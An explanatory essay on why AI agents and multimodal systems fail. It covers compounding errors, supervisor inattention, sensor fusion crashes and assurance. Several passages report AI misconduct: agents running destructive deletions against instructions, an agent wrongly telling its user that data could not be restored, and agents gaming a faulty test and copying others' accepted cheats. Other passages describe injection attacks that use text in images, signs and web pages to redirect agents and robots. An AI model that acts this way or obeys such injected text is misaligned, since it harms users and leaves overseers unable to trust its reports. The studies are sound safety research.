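The agent's conduct was poor. Its instructions prohibited destructive "git" commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a command to a hosting company, but the command clearly violated the rule's purpose. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it afterwards, based on the record of the session and a question that implied blame.

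Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. This complaint was exaggerated but had a sound basis. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose. These limits control where a token works but not which operations it can perform, so a token for managing production domains could probably still have deleted production storage, unless PocketOS had used a further method with finer permissions that Railway designed for outside apps.

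A token with narrower permissions or a way to undo the deletion would have prevented the loss even with the same model, though a better model might have stopped to ask. Railway has since delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its website. The delay protects equally against mistaken commands from agents, scripts and engineers.

People also delete things by mistake, and early reports may wrongly blame an AI. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) noted that the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found that human error caused the deletion,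 a backup had failed and no AI was involved. *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* (C21Media, 2026) carried the same denial. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, and it will not air until 2027. TV4 was investigating its own programme, so its finding is not independent, but it is better evidence than an anonymous claim.

### Small errors in long tasks

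A long task gives an agent more opportunities to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and one failed step ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step therefore finishes only about 37% of 100-step tasks, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes about 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the second agent's success rate also falls to about 37%.

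Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's tests, which measure the length of a task by how long a person needs for it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves over each equal stretch of time, like the amount of a radioactive substance. Writing T₅₀ for the task length at which it succeeds half the time, the length at which it succeeds with probability p is

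T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

By this formula, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its T₅₀, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of less than nine minutes. The formula fitted the data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had a T₅₀ of 59 minutes and reached 80% at 15 minutes, where the formula predicts 19.

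The formula assumes that agents never recover from a mistake, but real agents often run their code, see that it fails and repair it. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Ord took the good fit of a constant failure rate as a sign that the agents of the time recovered poorly. People seemed to recover better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

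Errors are not independent either. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but its success rate over 100 steps is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57,

well above 37%. Clustered errors therefore make the simple arithmetic too pessimistic about the average, although this agent will keep failing on the same half of its tasks. METR's results show a similar pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which 83% of agents' sets of repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

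Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's chance of failing probably falls as it gets further into a task. Agents would then be more reliable on very long tasks, and less reliable on short ones, than the half-life model predicts. Zhao objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that the chance of failing falls within a task. In the example above, the agent completes 68% of 50-step tasks and 57% of 100-step tasks. It appears to fail 32% of the time in the first 50 steps and only 17% of the time in the next 50. Its error rate never changes within a task, but the failure rate appears to drop because most attempts at the difficult tasks fail early.

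Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. The largest part of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists of material in the request. The experiments used an artificial task, so the size of the effect may differ in office work, but they are evidence against assuming that a model will do each step of a long job as well as it would in a short one.

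An early mistake can also cause later ones because it stays in the agent's input. In one of Epoch AI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and then analysed the resulting missing answers as if they were a real finding. For all these reasons, the 37% figure is a good reason to be cautious about long tasks, but it doesn't predict well how any particular agent will perform.

Supervisors need to know whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, as well as how often it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a consistency score. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves three tasks out of four and never solves the fourth scores 1 on every task. An agent that solves each task three times out of four scores 0.25.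 Both succeed 75% of the time, but the second agent's supervisor can't learn which tasks to check and so has to check them all.

Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models released over about two years and found that large gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent predicts its own failures. They left out the severity of harm because an average could hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. Newer models have appeared since February 2026, so the gap between gains in ability and reliability may have changed.

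### Supervisors who lose attention and skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, observed that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

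People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. In the 2018 Tempe crash, the person employed to monitor a self-driving test car was looking at a phone.

Taking over is hard as well. An operator who has not run a process by hand for months has lost some of the skill, yet needs more of it than usual because something has already gone wrong. It also takes time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Similarly, when a coding agent stops after 45 minutes of work, its supervisor has to read a long record before giving a sensible answer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated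 systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Some evidence suggests that AI tools reduce skill in this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

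### Success reports nobody checks

People who cannot follow every step usually rely on the agent's account of what it did. The model writes that account, so the account can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the work. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, an incident that Rabanser and colleagues mention. The user, Jason Lemkin, wrote that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

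False reports of success make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 jobs, but reports success on those 90 and on 5 of the 10 it failed. Its supervisor receives 95 reports of success and 5 of failure, so the failure rate looks like 5% when it is really 10%. If the supervisor checks 10 of the 95 reported successes at random, the chance of finding even one false report is only 43%.

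It is better to check the result itself, for example by counting the records in a restored database. Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of jobs, so companies use automated tests or have other agents check the work. Experiments with teams of agents show that both methods can fail.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that input.

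Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Seeing an accepted cheat in the record had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw one, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

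Agents might copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it gives them a working method. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the code the same and changed its label. A single line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but it doesn't explain all of the copying.

Catching the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Removing rejected work from the record is a possible remedy, which Vaid suggests for further research.

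Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In a separate test, some agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail, so cheating neighbours were not the only influence.

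How long the habit lasts is less clear. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, to 39% compared with 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. This suggests that the habit depends heavily on what remains in the agent's input.

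Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they arrived early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

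The experiments probably overstate how often agents would cheat in ordinary programming, where an honest solution can usually pass the tests. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so we can't assume that any company's models will avoid this failure.

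### Diffusion of responsibility

A team of agents can become less safe than its members even when none of them cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

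No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Even a perfect program that treated only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a developer who tests a model alone, or in a team on one task, cannot predict how a team will behave on another.

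Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, or to repair it when they saw that it missed patients. Users often want agents to keep to their assigned parts, but here that left no agent responsible for the whole task. These differences in behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements.

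Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did group chats. In the most effective remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to roughly the safety level of single agents. On the news task, it brought them close to that level, except with Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap.

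The study tested only Claude models and used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the correct standard. That is reasonable for sepsis, where a missed case would be fatal according to the task description, but it would be harder to defend where caution has serious downsides. Still, the remedy is easy to apply and familiar from human organisations, and it seems worth trying with other models.

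### When less supervision is safer

More supervision can make a system less safe if it uses up the supervisor's attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. In a five-day week, its user sees about one dangerous request among roughly a thousand harmless ones. The Therac-25's operators saw dozens of unexplained malfunctions on some days and learned to press "P" to continue.

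Agents may therefore protect people better by asking less often, if they ask about the right actions. Anthropic classed 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would ask for approval about 8 times in 1,000 actions. But an agent may not recognise an irreversible action. The PocketOS agent assumed that its command would affect only staging, so a rule that relied on the agent's judgement might not have stopped it. The service that carries out the action is better placed to require approval, because it can apply the same rule to every deletion, whatever the agent has assumed.

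Some systems may be safest when nobody has to watch them from moment to moment. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. A fully driverless car puts nobody in the position Bainbridge described, unlike a car that drives itself most of the time but needs a person to stay alert.

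Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it considered comparable. The result is also much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so only three or four deaths would be expected with human drivers over the same distance, too few for a firm comparison.

Waymo's record is a good argument for removing the driver from a well-tested car, but the argument does not easily apply to general agents. Waymo's cars do one kind of job, and the company tested them for years with people at the wheel. Remote staff can also advise a car when it encounters something confusing. If the car still cannot work out what to do, it can usually slow down or pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through a payment run may leave some people paid twice and others not at all.

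## Systems that combine several kinds of input

Multimodal systems accept more than one kind of input. Waymo's driverless cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A chatbot may receive a photograph and a spoken question about it. These two systems combine their inputs in different ways, so they fail differently.

An extra input may repeat something the system already measures, as when a radar and a camera detect the same lorry. Comparing the two can then reveal errors in either. An extra input may also add information the system would otherwise lack, as when a user attaches a photograph of a rash to a question about it. The photograph makes a better answer possible, but the system has nothing to check it against.

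### Three ways to combine inputs

In the simplest design, several sensors measure the same quantity and a computer compares their readings. Many Airbus airliners have three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the computer can use the middle reading. If the readings are 5.1, 5.3 and 74.5 degrees, the middle value is 5.3. The average would be 28.3, an angle at which an airliner would normally stall. With only two sensors, the computer can detect that one is wrong but can't identify which.

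When every sensor works but none is exact, a weighted average is better than a vote. If two independent measurements of a distance have typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average has a typical error of

σ₁σ₂ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

With errors of 3 and 4 metres, the combined error is 12/5, or 2.4 metres, so even the poorer sensor improves the result.

A second design gives each kind of sensor its own detector and merges what the detectors report. In a self-driving car this usually works as follows:

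1. Each detector turns raw signals into a list of objects. Radar is good at measuring speed, lidar at measuring position and shape, and a camera at telling a bicycle from a bin.
2. A matching program works out which detections belong to the same object.
3. A merging program settles on one label, position and speed for each object.
4. A tracking program links the object's positions over time and predicts where it will go.
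5. A planning program steers and brakes to avoid it.

The extra sensors help because they tend to fail in different conditions. Darkness and glare affect cameras but not radar. Suppose the odds that a faint shape is a person are 1 to 100, and that the camera and the lidar are each 20 times more likely to raise an alarm if a person is there than if no one is. An alarm from the camera alone raises the odds to 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%. If the lidar independently raises an alarm too, the odds become 400 to 100, a probability of 80%. If the same reflection always sets off both, the probability stays at about 17% after the second alarm.

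The third design uses one model for all kinds of input. A program cuts a picture into small squares, a recording into short slices and a text into tokens. A learned function converts each piece into a list of numbers, and all the lists have the same length. The model then processes the lists as one sequence and produces text or, in some robots, movements. When two inputs conflict, the model's behaviour depends on its training, because engineers do not write a rule for which input to trust.

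Researchers have found evidence of this sharing inside models. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. One neuron responded to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found similar neurons in models that had originally learned only from text. Changing those neurons could remove a concept from a model's caption for a picture, so the neurons helped produce the caption.

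A shared representation lets a model use what it learned from text when it interprets pictures. A detector trained on a fixed set of labels has no label for a sofa that has fallen off a lorry, but a general model can name the sofa and may have learned from text that drivers should avoid furniture in the road.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed dangerously high. MCAS was conventional software, and engineers had written all its rules. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one during each flight.

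On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the other never exceeded about 15. Averaging the two would have given about 45 degrees, still far above the level at which MCAS acted. Boeing's revised software compares the sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The software can't determine which sensor is right, but disabling MCAS is reasonable because the aircraft can fly safely without it.

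Voting among three sensors would have handled both of these faults, but it fails when two sensors go wrong together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions as it climbed away from Bilbao. The computers relied on the two that agreed and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. Nobody was hurt. Having three identical sensors did not protect against ice, which could freeze more than one of them at once. A sensor that worked on a different principle might have done better.

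### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

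The self-driving system reported no sensor failure during the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But it kept changing its label for her and its prediction of where she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
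| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software merged the three kinds of sensor with a priority scheme that favoured some sensors over others and recent detections over older ones. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Speed cannot be calculated from a single position. If a person walks 1.4 metres to the right in one second, two positions are enough to show that she is crossing the road, but a program that discards the first cannot tell from the second whether she is moving.

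The software also made assumptions based on the label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing if it had labelled her as a pedestrian for long enough, but it never gave her that label. Uber knew that people might cross in the middle of a block, since its test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times and its training prepared operators for such crossings.

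The detectors classified the object inconsistently, but they kept detecting something. A program that tracked any solid object, whatever its label, might have predicted the collision much earlier. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes.

The delay turned an easy stop into a very hard one. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d. At the first detection, the car was travelling at 19.8 metres per second with about 107 metres to go, so it needed only

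19.8² / (2 × 107) ≈ 1.8 m/s²,

which is gentle braking. When the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left and needed roughly 8.4 m/s². Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², although police estimated that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road.

The software then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After that second, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit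 the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, with a separate radar and camera, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Adding one set of sensors therefore led the engineers to disable an independent check. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that a standard car would avoid a dummy or slow down considerably before hitting it.

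The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had earlier gone from two operators in each car to one.

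Much of what went wrong at Tempe was ordinary engineering, though the crash is often cited as a failure of AI. The unstable labels probably came from trained models, but people designed the software to discard an object's history and to pause before braking, and they chose to switch off Volvo's system. Uber's engineers could find those decisions and reverse them, much as AECL's engineers could repair the flag in the Therac-25.

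### Text inside pictures

A shared representation of pictures and text creates a weakness that separate detectors mostly lack. CLIP has one network that converts a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training makes the lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. To classify a picture, a user supplies possible labels and a program picks the one whose list is most similar to the picture's.

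CLIP also learned to read, so words in a picture could determine its answer. The Decoder reports that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". When Goh and colleagues wrote the same word eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI attributes this to neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name or symbol. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP label the dog as a piggy bank.

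The percentages make CLIP look more certain than it was. CLIP multiplies each similarity by about 100 before converting it into a probability, so small differences have large effects. If there are two labels, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.25, the first gets a probability of

1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%.

CLIP made this mistake much less often when people added descriptions such as "an apple with a note saying iPod" to the list of labels. Its internal numbers evidently contained information about both the fruit and the note, but the original list had forced a choice between them.

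Later models can describe such a scene in a sentence, which removes part of the problem. But in *SCAM*, Westerhoff and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside misleading handwritten words and found that the words still reduced the accuracy of the multimodal models they tested. Models with larger language components were less vulnerable, even though they were better at reading the text.

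### One input overriding another

Text supplied alongside a picture can also mislead a model. In *Words or Vision*, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a picture, a question about it and a passage of text that sometimes contradicted the picture. The models tended to follow the text even when the picture clearly showed the right answer. Larger language components reduced this tendency only slightly.

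Some robots run on models that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) tested such models on simulated tasks with a robot arm. Rewording the instruction made little difference to their success, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether, so this was not evidence of good language understanding. Moderate changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position could reduce success from 95% to below 30%.

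This probably happens because the scene alone usually identified the task during training. If a bowl and a plate always appeared with the instruction to put the bowl on the plate, a model could succeed by looking only at the objects. This is another case of underspecification, which developers can reduce by pairing the same scene with different instructions, or the same question with a true and a false passage. Neither experiment included models from late 2026, which may handle these conflicts better.

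When inputs conflict, no single rule about which one to trust would be right in every case. If a user writes "this is my sister" under a photograph, the model should normally accept the caption, because nothing in the picture could confirm or refute it. If the user writes that a red light is green, the model should trust the picture. A designer of a narrow system can set a rule for each known conflict, as Boeing eventually did for its two sensors. A general model has to judge each case, and even a test of 20 kinds of picture with 20 kinds of text has 400 combinations.

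### Errors that cross from one channel to another

When one component turns sound or images into words, the next may have no access to the original. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested an OpenAI program that converts speech into text. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and this happened more often when speakers paused for longer. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the transcriber's failure becomes an external fault for any component that reads the transcript. A program that summarises a medical appointment from the transcript alone can't check it against the recording, so it may add an invented sentence to the patient's notes.

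A single model that takes in sound directly avoids this handover and can use a speaker's tone as well as the words. But the handover lets a person check the transcript against the recording. The corresponding stage is much harder to inspect in a model that never writes the words down.

An agent that reads words in a picture may also treat them as an instruction. Strangers can therefore try to direct an agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen through text on a web page, or a robot through a sign it passes. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) tested whether misleading signs could redirect vehicles and drones controlled by multimodal models. The highest success rates were 95.5% for a drone that followed objects, 81.8% for a driving system and 68.1% for a drone that had to choose a landing place. The researchers searched for wording that worked well and mostly used simulations and recorded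 scenes, so these figures show what a determined attacker might achieve, not the risk to an ordinary robotaxi.

Defences against hostile instructions have improved. When Anthropic began testing a browser agent in August 2025, it reported that they succeeded in 23.6% of its trials without new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. By November, it reported that the rate was about 1% for a newer model in a different test. Those trials covered instructions placed anywhere in web pages and e-mails, not only in pictures. Even a 1% success rate is a serious risk, because an attacker can try many times.

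### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

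Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out that the last three followed a software update on 6 November meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. By the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also covers a second recall, which concerned manual traffic control. Rivers reports that cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

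The most detailed public explanation comes from an earlier recall. In April 2026 Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stated in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone, but the field for the cause of the defect is blank.

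The words "and/or" cover two different faults. Better sensors or more training examples might help if the software did not recognise the cones, but another sensor would make no difference if it recognised them and gave more weight to avoiding something else. The phrase Wilkins quotes from the November notice, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", is no more precise. None of these accounts mentions a broken sensor or a conflict between sensors, so the incidents are not evidence that sensor fusion failed.

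They show that the first repair was not enough. By 29 June, every car covered by the first recall had software that was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detected one. It is unclear whether the same fault caused the November entries. Waymo had also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and let remote staff help more. Information about planned roadworks is a useful extra input because it can be right when the cameras and lidar are no help, but it will not cover a lane that police closed five minutes ago.

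### What is new about combining inputs

Engineers have been combining sensors for decades. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a method for updating an estimate with each new measurement, giving more weight to the more reliable information. Apollo spacecraft used a version of it to correct their estimated course from sightings of stars. Voting and merged detectors belong to this tradition, even when some detectors are trained models. Adding a radar to a camera does not create a new kind of system, though these systems can fail badly, as at Tempe.

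Shared representations are a stronger candidate for a real difference between modern and older systems. In older systems, each input had a fixed meaning. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor could give MCAS a wrong angle, with fatal results, but it could not change MCAS's task. A multimodal agent, however, may start doing something else because a photograph contains text that it treats as an instruction. Each input can therefore cause a much wider range of errors, and engineers can't list them by considering what each sensor measures.

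Ordinary software can also treat input as instructions. Since the late 1990s, attackers have typed database commands into website forms, and badly written websites have carried them out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text cannot act as a command. Multimodal models have no equally reliable separation, because the user's request and the words in a photograph reach the model as parts of one sequence. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to ignore instructions in pictures, which makes such failures rarer but does not rule them out. If a stranger's sign or web page must never trigger a certain action, a company still has to put the restriction outside the model, for example with an ordinary program that blocks any payment the user has not confirmed.

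## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

Attackers hid commands in website forms long before anyone could hide them in a photograph, and the other properties of modern AI have precedents too. It is therefore tempting to conclude that AI differs from older software only in degree. The best argument for a difference of kind starts from assurance, the evidence and reasoning that justify relying on a system:

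1. Software safety rests on a written specification, representative tests, a fixed version, independent backups and a person who can take over.
2. Modern AI systems weaken all five of these supports at once.
3. A change that defeats the methods of assurance is a change of kind.

This argument does not depend on AI being intelligent or having its own goals, so people who regard language models as large statistical programs can accept it. For each property of modern AI, the table lists the support that property weakens most, the closest older example, and a remedy engineers can already use.

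| Property | Support it weakens most | Nearest older example | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned from data | Written specification | Credit scoring by logistic regression | Have an ordinary program or a proof checker check each output |
| Many tasks | Representative tests | Spreadsheets | Approve a short list of uses and test each one |
| Change after deployment | Fixed version | The X-15's adaptive flight controller | Freeze the weights and require approval for risky notes |
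| Little supervision | A person who can take over | Automated share trading | Narrow permissions, and delays that make actions reversible |
| Several kinds of input | Independent backups | Identical aircraft sensors that freeze together | A separate check with its own sensor, outside the model |

The pairings are approximate. Learned behaviour also makes it harder to choose representative tests, and the use of one general model by many organisations undermines independent backups at least as much as mixed inputs do. The older examples are precedents, but most have only one of the five properties. The X-15's controller, for instance, adapted in flight, but it had a single job and a pilot on board.

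### Older software without the supports

A lot of older software lacked some of these supports. The Therac-25 had too little independent hardware protection, and Knight Capital's staff could not take over in time. Even careful engineers have never been able to rely on testing alone for the most demanding uses. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If n tests produce no failures, they support a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. Showing that software meets the regulators' target would therefore take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead rely heavily on reviewing requirements and reading code, and the regulators require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time it runs.

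So the five supports describe good practice better than they describe usual practice. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a missing support may still have been available. AECL could have kept the older machine's protective circuits, and Knight could have had a second person check the eighth server. But the developer of a general assistant cannot write down the right response to every request, however careful it is. Aviation engineers who use a learned model also lose much of what lets them manage without 3 billion hours of tests, because they can't read its weights as they would read code.

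### What engineers can restore

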